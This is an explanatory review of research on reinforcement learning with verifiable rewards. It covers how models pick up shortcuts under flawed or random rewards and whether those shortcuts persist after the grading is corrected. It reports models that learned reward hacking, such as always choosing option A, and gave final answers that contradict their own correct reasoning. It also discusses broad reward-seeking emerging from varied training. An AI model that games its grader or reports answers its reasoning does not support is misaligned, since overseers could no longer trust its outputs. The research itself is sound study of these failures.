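Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of the $G$ outputs in a group are right, the expected damage, meaning the advantage that right answers should have received and did not, is

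$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 outputs, the formula gives 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are right, so it doesn't simply favour strong models. It also measures how much of the correct lesson the model misses, which can explain a smaller loss but not a gain.

### Had the model seen the problems before?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were already in the pretraining text. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could continue it word for word and whether they gave the right answer.

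| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Right answer from the partial problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

For example, when Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. It could not do this with the newer problems in LiveMathBench.

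Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that random rewards succeeded on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination.

The "correct" reward gave partial credit for close answers, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Half of the reward depended on the absolute error and half on the relative error, so the rounding rule's answer of 62,998 for a true sum of 62,948 would have received about 0.5. The researchers also reported the average reward rather than the share of exact answers, so better estimates could account for some of the improvement.

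A newer experiment shows that random rewards can help without contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used generated word problems and two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B. They collected outputs from both copies, assigned the rewards at random and trained both copies on the same outputs and rewards. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

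| Source of the outputs | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training copy gained more from the same data, so the difference must come from the model. In the run that reached 80%, that copy learned from outputs that were nearly all wrong. The best runs are exceptional, though, and even the average gains should be interpreted cautiously. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so random drift could raise the average.

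Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, a copy of the model from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Some of the gain may come from putting the answer where the grader looks for it. But the model cannot have learned how to solve word problems from random tokens, so this is very strong evidence that training can bring out an ability the model already had.

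The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the dispute open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping. The explanations are also compatible. Random rewards can strengthen a format, a habit such as writing code, or access to a memorised answer. Which of these raises the score depends on the model and the test. The summary of the published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control in future experiments. If they produce the same gain as a new grader, the gain is not evidence that the grader taught the model anything.

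### What recall looks like inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that training with uninformative rewards had made it recall answers. They first measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)\right)$$

Here $P(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

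As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the prompt, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated control, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. They take this pattern as a sign that Qwen had formed a direct link from the question to a stored answer.

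The rise in perplexity for the full text is weak evidence of that, because GRPO never trains a model to predict questions and can easily make it worse at predicting them. Perplexity for the answers could also fall because the model really improved at mathematics. The contrasts with LiveMathBench and with the other models are stronger evidence for the memory explanation.

The researchers copied internal states from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to find where recall happens. The MLPs mattered more than the attention heads. The effect of copying stayed strong through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They think layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and later layers adapt the model's internal state to it.

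They checked this by resetting some of the trained model's MLPs to their original weights. The table shows accuracy on the problems they classed as memorised, meaning those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

| MLPs with their original weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

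Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their original weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% regardless of which layers were restored. Keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 was not enough to produce the gain on MinervaMath, where accuracy was 46%, slightly below the original model's.

The problem selection is a weakness. The researchers chose problems that the original model first got wrong, but in this test it solved 78% of those from MATH-500. Its success must have varied a lot between attempts or test settings, so the results on some of these problems may reflect luck rather than memory. MinervaMath is also a doubtful example of contamination, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of each.

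Yan and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the effect. In each layer they tested, they picked ten highly active neurons that promoted tokens from the right answer, then multiplied the neurons' activity by a constant. In layer 18, reducing the activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Scaling had no consistent effect on the uncontaminated test.

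The changes are modest, and the researchers used the right answer to help choose which neurons to scale. Strengthening neurons that promote the right answer could raise accuracy even if the model had calculated that answer. The lack of an effect on new problems is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Why recalling an answer differs from applying a heuristic

Memorising 48 × 39 = 1872 teaches a model nothing about 49 × 39. The heuristic of multiplying the last digits still works there, and correctly predicts that the product, 1911, ends in 1. Unlike a stored answer, a heuristic applies to a whole family of questions, including ones the model has never seen, but it fails when its conditions don't hold.

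Memorised answers and heuristics therefore need different tests. Changing the numbers in a memorised problem should make recall useless. A heuristic can still work after that change and fail only on particular numbers, as the rounding rule does when the two rounding errors are large. A new benchmark of similar problems is thus a good test for memorised answers but a poor one for a heuristic that works on most such problems.

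Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, which memorised answers can't explain. When they rewrote the same problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It seems to have learned a general way of calculating that depends on how a problem is presented, in addition to any memorised answers. Contamination experiments alone therefore don't show that reward training favours heuristics over algorithms.

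### What the untrained model can do in many attempts

If reward training only strengthens what a model already does, the model should be able to solve the same problems before that training, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after training with a reward for correct answers.

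The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, the untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Contamination is unlikely to explain this lead, because even the mathematics-specialised Qwen model could complete few of those problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and still reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and after training it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But if each model gets several attempts per problem, the trained model's score can never exceed 50%, while the untrained model's reaches 52% with seven attempts.

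Yue and colleagues also report that, before reward training, the models already gave reasonable probabilities to the reasoning they wrote afterward. They conclude that current reward training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions could expand what it was able to solve.

However, a model given many attempts can also find the right answer by guessing. If it knows only the size and last digit of 48 × 39, it has 80 candidates left, and 128 random guesses among them would include the right one about 80% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

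To check whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing, the researchers read solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model had answered correctly at least once. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, but the samples are small. The untrained models also caught up with the trained ones in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is much harder.

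In reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues point to their stricter count, which requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. By that count, the trained model stayed ahead through 1,024 attempts on two of five tests. This is good evidence that untrained models don't always catch up. It doesn't settle whether the trained model had learned new methods, because a method the model used once in 100,000 attempts before training would not show up in 1,024.

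Saying that the model "already had" a procedure means little without stating how many attempts the model needed to produce it, since random typing would eventually produce any proof. It is more useful to ask how often the original model produced the procedure and whether the trained model applies it to new inputs.

### When the reward selects an algorithm

Chen and colleagues note that models trained with verifiable rewards have reached human-level performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. These results make it hard to deny that such models can reason, but they don't show whether the reward training added new procedures. It is also still unclear which training conditions produce shortcuts.

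Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a task where every part of the process is visible. The model gets a list of 1s and −1s and has to find their product, called the parity. For −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, the running products are −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, so the answer is −1. Writing out the running products is an easy algorithm, but learning to give the answer directly is extremely hard for a neural network when the list is long.

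In one experiment, small transformers were trained from scratch on lists of 50 values. The answer included the running products in 25% of the examples and only the final result in the rest. After about 13 million examples, the models still did no better than guessing when they always chose the most likely next token. GRPO with a reward for the final answer then quickly raised their accuracy to 100%, and their answers grew from 1 value to 50.

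The new ability was less sudden than it appeared, because the model sometimes used it before the reward training. When sampled at that stage, the model wrote out the running products in about 25% of its answers and got those right. It guessed in the other 75% and was right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. Always choosing the most likely token hid this ability. If $p$ is the share of long answers, the model then continues past the first value only when $p$ is greater than $(1-p)/2$, the share of short answers that start with the same value. This requires $p$ to be above one third, and it was about 25%.

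Reward training changes $p$ because long answers are right more often. Suppose each round keeps only the right answers and trains the model to reproduce them. After one round, the share of long answers is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.40$$

which is already above one third. The algorithm came from the examples in pretraining, and the reward selected it. When the researchers started the reward training too early, the answers could get longer without becoming reliably right.

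The same calculation shows when rewarding correct answers would remove a heuristic more slowly, or not at all. The table is for a hypothetical model that produces 25% of its answers with an algorithm that is always right and the rest with a heuristic.

| Heuristic | Share of right answers | Rounds until the algorithm is in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two values | 50% | 2 |
| Rounding rule, mixed endings | 74% | 4 |
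| A better heuristic | 95% | 22 |
| Rounding rule, convenient endings | 100% | Never |

In this simple model, the heuristic lasts longer the better it works on the training questions. These figures are probably too favourable to the algorithm, because real training can also favour whichever method is more common, as the equations from Shang and colleagues show.

The parity test used new lists of the same length as the training lists. There are about $10^{15}$ possible lists of that length, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but the result doesn't show that it could handle longer lists. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same pattern in small models trained to multiply and in Llama models trained on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

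### When the original model almost never succeeds

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment goes a little further, because the model had to combine steps it could already do separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was good at single operations but much worse at long expressions. After training with the closeness reward, its single-attempt score on unseen problems with 5 or 10 steps was higher than the original model's best-of-16 score. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not reach its own best-of-16 score.

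A trained model can exceed the best of 16 without learning a new procedure. A model that gets each step right 74% of the time solves about 5% of ten-step problems in one attempt and about 55% in at least one of 16 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it solves 60% in one attempt with the same method. The test problems also had the same number of steps as the training problems, so they don't show whether the model can solve longer ones.

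The robot-sorting experiment by Sun, Cao and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that reward training can build a new procedure. The original model solved none of the tasks, and it had no ready solutions to recall because the programming language was made up. Even after the warm-up with partial credit, at most about one in 600 groups of 16 programs would contain a complete solution, yet the model eventually solved nearly all the tasks.

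Even there, training needed those rare successes to build on. Before training, the model could presumably also write ordinary programs and follow the rules of a new language. Reward training seems to have combined such abilities into a working procedure, which is more than producing a familiar solution more often.

A model's starting score is a poor guide to how much reward training will improve it. Mao and colleagues used the same correct rewards to train two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B that both started at 3.5% on the generated problems. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Checkpoints from later in pretraining improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones, and by mid-training some runs made large gains with either. An experiment that compares two graders therefore has to start both runs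 from the same checkpoint, because matching the starting scores is not enough.

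## Does a shortcut last once the grading is corrected?

Suppose a model has learned the rounding rule from the worksheet with convenient endings, and its trainers then switch to sums with mixed endings. Column addition now gets more reward, so the model may drop the rule. The rule is entrenched if having learned it still affects the model after the correction. Researchers can measure this by comparing the model with a copy that started from the same checkpoint but was never trained on the worksheet.

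The model can differ from the copy in two ways. It may need more training to learn column addition, say 300 steps instead of 100. Or it may catch up on the corrected sums but keep rounding elsewhere, for example in word problems. Either can happen without the other, so a full test has to count the training steps and measure how often the shortcut appears on other inputs.

After 10 steps of training on Alam and Rastogi's sorting reward, the model could still learn from the answer-only reward, but after 30 steps, switching to the answer-only reward did not improve it even on its training questions.

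### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game, kept using a shortcut after the task changed. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles successfully.

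This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was for. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that its agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but mostly by bumping into it on the way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

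A little variety in training can help a lot. The agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a region around the top right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

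All these agents saw the varied positions from the start of training. The results therefore show how to prevent the shortcut, but not whether an agent that has already learned to run to the right would unlearn it.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, taught language models a shortcut and then tried to remove it. They turned GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into multiple-choice questions with four options, using wrong options that reflected common mistakes. They made two versions of the 1,266 training questions, one with the right answer always at option A and one with the options shuffled. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, using three random seeds. They rewarded the right option and the required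 format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning.

In the always-A version, the grader rewarded only correct answers, but choosing A earned that reward every time. A model that sometimes made mistakes when solving the problems therefore earned more reward by always choosing A.

The test had 135 new questions with shuffled options, on which always choosing A gets about 25% right.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Chose A |
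|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy and rarely fell back on A. This may be because a model that already solves nearly every problem gains little by switching to the shortcut, and most of its outputs earn the same reward, so GRPO has little difference in reward to learn from. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B suggests that being fairly good at the problems isn't enough to protect a model.

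The order of training probably made the shortcut easier to learn. The models had to answer with only a letter in the first stage, gave the letter before their reasoning in the second, and reasoned first only in the third. A model could therefore have learned to answer A while it had no room to work anything out. Training that began with written reasoning might have produced a weaker shortcut.

### Right reasoning, wrong letter

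In one test question, juice box A costs $4, B costs $5 more than A, and C costs $7 more than A. The task is to find how much more C costs than B. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then answered A.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They measured it with a strict check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and a more lenient one, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The table shows how often the lenient check found correct reasoning followed by a wrong option.

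| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | After 200 corrective steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The strict check gave lower figures after always-A training, 28.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. The judge may be too lenient, since it also gave 31% for Gemma3-1B after shuffled training, but leniency can't easily explain a rise from 5.7% to 65.9%.

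That 65.9% is close to the maximum of about 75% for a model that always chooses A, because such a model gets about a quarter of the questions right by luck. If Qwen2.5-3B chose A nearly every time, its reasoning was right on almost nine in ten of the questions where A was wrong. After learning the shortcut, the model could still solve the problems but no longer used its result to choose the letter, which should be much easier to repair than a lost ability.

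### What 200 corrective steps changed

The researchers then trained the always-A models for 200 more steps on the shuffled questions. Some came close to the models that had trained on shuffled questions from the start. Qwen2.5-3B's answers almost never contradicted its reasoning after this training, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's still did on about a quarter of the questions. Some models also kept choosing A too often, even on the math questions they were training on.

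The corrected reward may work slowly because it doesn't specifically penalize choosing A. With shuffled options, always choosing A earns 25%, the same as always choosing B. The reward favours outputs whose letter matches a correct solution, and these may be rare at first. Suppose a model chooses A 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other letters. On a question whose answer is B, C or D, a group of 16 outputs would contain a right answer only about 5% of the time. An exact-match reward faces the same bottleneck on very hard problems, although in this case the model may know the answer.

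The habit of choosing A was more persistent outside mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 24 to 32% of them after shuffled training and on 72 to 80% after always-A training. After the corrective steps, two of its three runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions. Two runs of Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 76% and 72%.

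The 84% is 42 of only 50 answers, with an uncertainty range of roughly 71% to 92%, so it isn't evidence that the correction made the habit stronger. But the gap from the shuffled-training runs is far too large to be chance. The habit remained on inputs that the corrected training did not cover, which is entrenchment in the second sense.

The habit of choosing option A extended beyond mathematics in a test with one extra prompt, which offered a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when killing was option A and in none when it was option B, so the model had learned to prefer a position and showed no sign of preferring the content. After the corrective steps, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

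The experiment provides less evidence about delay, because the researchers compared the corrected models with ones that had completed the whole shuffled curriculum. To measure delay, they would have had to give the original models the same 200 steps on shuffled questions and compare the speed of learning. The correction was also short, and a longer one might have removed more of the habit.

### Suppressed or gone?

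A model that has stopped using a shortcut can quickly take it up again. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit a faulty reward. After 80 steps with the correct reward, it exploited the task only 3% of the time. When the faulty reward came back, the rate returned to a sustained 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model. The output of a separate probe for the exploit strategy barely changed during the correction.

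The sevenfold difference in speed suggests that the correct reward suppressed the strategy without erasing it. But some of the difference could come from general practice at the task. A copy trained only with the correct reward would be a better comparison than an untrained one.

How trainers correct the data also matters. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures where the position of a small box often revealed the class. They then trained the networks further on 2,500 pictures without the box. The table shows one network, for which 60% of the original training pictures contained the box.

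| Test pictures | Result after the correction |
|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% right |
| Box in the usual place for the class | 98.4% right |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% right |
| Box in place, picture swapped for a random one | 83.4% of answers followed the box |

This network learned to recognise objects to some extent, but it still followed the box whenever there was one. Testing it only on clean pictures would not reveal this. Those pictures had no box, so training on them never penalised the rule. Higher learning rates could change the network's method, but Lubana and colleagues warn that they are also likely to damage useful features from the earlier training.

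Shuffling the options is a better correction than removing the cue because it makes the shortcut fail during training. But shuffling does this only for the questions in the training set. For Mishra and colleagues' models, MMLU was like the pictures with the box, because the shortcut still applied there and training had never penalized it.

### Networks that change method on their own

The strongest reason to expect shortcuts to fade is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later switches to a general method without any change to the objective. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

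Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

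By then the network was adding by rotation, much like the Clock method in larger models. It used only five rotation frequencies, so the researchers could remove those five at any point in training to see how much the network depended on them, and they found that the change was gradual.

| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies |
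| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely more and more on rotation, while its results on seen and unseen pairs barely changed |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and the results on unseen pairs suddenly improved |

For about 8,000 passes, test scores showed no sign that a general method was forming. A researcher who stopped the run after 5,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

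The main driver was weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,u$$

Here $u$ is the change computed from the training examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With the values Nanda and colleagues used, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. If training on the examples stops reinforcing a weight, it falls to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000.

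Memorising needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general method needs the same weights however many examples there are. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that the general method is therefore more efficient with enough data, and that weight decay strengthens it at the expense of memorisation. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on this task without weight decay or some other regularisation (a constraint that favours simpler solutions), and weaker decay delayed it. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, which held roughly, but not at the extremes. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that stronger decay also speeds up grokking on a reasoning task.

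### Why weight decay may not rescue a reward-trained model

Unlike a memorised table, a shortcut usually needs little machinery. "Always choose A" needs far less than solving a word problem, and no more for a million questions than for a thousand. If weight decay favours whichever method fits the training data with less machinery, it should favour this shortcut over the mathematics. A large bag of heuristics might need more machinery than column addition, in which case weight decay could favour the addition algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of such a switch in Pythia-6.9B.

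Weight decay also has very little time to shrink weights during reward training. At the learning rate Alam and Rastogi used, one millionth, even decay as strong as Nanda and colleagues' would shrink a weight by only about 0.1% in 1,000 steps. Mishra and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, and left the original weights fixed. Decay on an adapter moves the model back towards its original behaviour, which may help remove a newly learned shortcut but does nothing to remove heuristics from pretraining.

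The objectives also differ. A network trained to predict answers always has some loss left to reduce, so its weights keep changing even after it gets every training example right. GRPO, however, stops changing the model once a shortcut earns full reward on every output.

Nanda and colleagues are cautious about extending their analysis to larger models, because those models use many more circuits on much harder tasks. A general method does not necessarily replace the old rules in those models either. Beckmann and Queloz say that language models often keep simple heuristics alongside more general mechanisms.

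### Sudden jumps in reward training

Sun and colleagues also call the sudden jump in their robot-sorting run "grokking", but it resembles grokking mostly in the shape of the curve. Their model had not memorised the training tasks before the jump, because it could hardly solve any of them.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives such jumps without weight decay. When training mixes short and long tasks, the short ones keep improving the model's internal features even after their rewards have levelled off. This eventually makes the next length solvable, and its success rate then rises quickly. The plateau lasts longer when the gap in difficulty is wider. On this account, a plateau can end by itself, but only if the easier tasks exercise skills that the harder ones need, and a shortcut for the easier tasks would bypass those skills.

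*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) shows that language models can abandon a shortcut even when the reward rules stay the same. The task was Countdown, where a model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, as in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. The reward was 0.1 for the format and up to 0.9 for a correct equation. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters often learned to collect the 0.1 first and stopped showing their work. In some runs the 1.5-billion model later began to reason again and its reward rose sharply, but in others it never did. The 7-billion model skipped this stage.

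Escaping the shortcut seems to have depended on finding enough correct answers by chance. Raising the group size from 4 to 16 outputs at the start of training helped the smallest Qwen model escape. Two small Llama 3.2 models could not escape with groups of four, but each did in two of three runs with larger groups. The mix of puzzles also mattered. When the researchers left out the hardest kinds, none of three runs escaped, while all three did when training used only the longer puzzles. The researchers suggest that harder puzzles supply varied, high-reward attempts that the model can learn from. Three runs per condition is very few, but the result is a reason not to assume that easier questions always help a model escape a shortcut.

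Models that abandoned one shortcut did not always learn a general method. The Llama models that did so mostly guessed a single equation and filled the rest of the response with repeated answers or gibberish. When the researchers first taught Llama-3.2-3B the required format from worked examples, reward training went much as it did for the Qwen models.

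## Which ways of grading discourage shortcuts, and what do they cost?

Shuffling the answer options weakened the habit of choosing A because A was no longer reliably correct. A grader can discourage a shortcut only on questions where the shortcut and the algorithm give different answers, so changing the questions is often the easiest remedy.

### Questions on which the methods disagree

Random questions can be surprisingly bad for distinguishing between methods. For example, suppose a rule adds column by column but carries a 1 only when the two digits immediately to the right add up to 10 or more, so it misses any carry from further right. On three-digit sums, it fails only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits produce a carry. This happens 4.5% of the time with random digits, so the rule scores 95.5% on a random test.

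Five chosen sums are much more informative. The rounding rule in the table keeps the first two digits of each number, as it did for 34,712 + 28,236.

| Sum | Column addition | Rounding rule | One-column carry | What the sum tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 + 279 | 627 | 627 | 627 | Nothing new (a control) |
| 346 + 277 | 623 | **633** | 623 | Large rounding errors |
| 358 + 249 | 607 | 607 | **507** | A carry that passes through a 9 |
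| 21,314 + 34,253 | 55,567 | **54,997** | 55,567 | Length without carries |
| 47,358 + 52,649 | 100,007 | **99,997** | **99,907** | Length and a long carry |

The wrong answers, in bold, form a different pattern for each rule. A model that gets the fourth sum right and fails only on the fifth probably has trouble with carries, not length. A real test would need dozens of sums of each kind, since one answer can be right by luck.

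A tester can ask each multiple-choice question four times, with the right option in a different position each time, and count it as solved only if the model is always right. A model that always chooses A then scores 0% instead of 25%. The renaming test that Helff and colleagues used on logic puzzles works similarly.

Diagnostic cases can also go into the training data. The simple model of the parity experiment keeps only the right answers in each round. If 25% of outputs initially use column addition and the rest use the one-column rule, column addition takes 24 rounds to reach a majority on random three-digit sums. It takes only five if a fifth of the questions have a carry that passes through a 9.

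The drawback is that someone has to suspect the shortcut first. The five sums would not catch a method that fails at twelve digits. Cases used in training also lose some of their value as a test, because the model may learn a special rule for them. The tester therefore has to hold back other kinds of cases, such as sums with longer carry chains.

### When more variety helps

Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Adding X-rays from the same hospitals, with the same share of sick patients at each, would not fix this because the hospital would still help predict the disease. Balancing sick and healthy patients within each hospital would remove that link, even with fewer X-rays.

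The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, makes this more exact. If training reproduces each output in proportion to its reward $w$, the share of outputs with some trait changes in one round by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the others, and the bars denote averages. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait earn more than average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model trained by GRPO, in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still spread when it was correlated with quality, and declined when the correlation was negative.

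New data therefore discourages a shortcut by lowering the covariance between using the shortcut and getting reward. Sums with mixed endings lower it for the rounding rule, but word problems about apples, trains and money don't if all their numbers have convenient endings.

The number of training domains may by itself matter less than people expect. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Before reward training, the model solved 32.3% of about 300 held-out tasks. It solved 53.9% after training on eight domains, such as debugging and security, 53.6% after training on four, and 49.2% after training on two, although the two-domain run used only about 800 tasks. The model also improved in domains it had not trained on.

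Varied training can also favour an unwanted strategy. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one of these, because working out what the grader rewards can help on any task.

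A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a narrow habit starts out a thousand times as common as reward-seeking, and each update multiplies the weight of any strategy it rewards by 1.01. If 1,000 updates all cover one kind of task, they reward both strategies equally, so the habit remains a thousand times as common. If the updates are split evenly across ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit is rewarded 100 times while reward-seeking is rewarded all 1,000 times. Reward-seeking then ends up about eight times as common as any one habit.

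*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Variety can therefore remove narrow shortcuts but leave a broader one. This isn't a reason to train narrowly, because variety should help careful reasoning in the same way.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Later stages of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much about variety.

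### Adding rewards or multiplying them

Developers often want a correct answer in a particular format. They can add the accuracy and format scores or multiply them, and the choice matters most on hard questions. Suppose each score is 0 or 1, and a GRPO group has eight outputs.

| Outputs | Reward if added | Advantage | Reward if multiplied | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, bad format | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
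| Three wrong answers, good format | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
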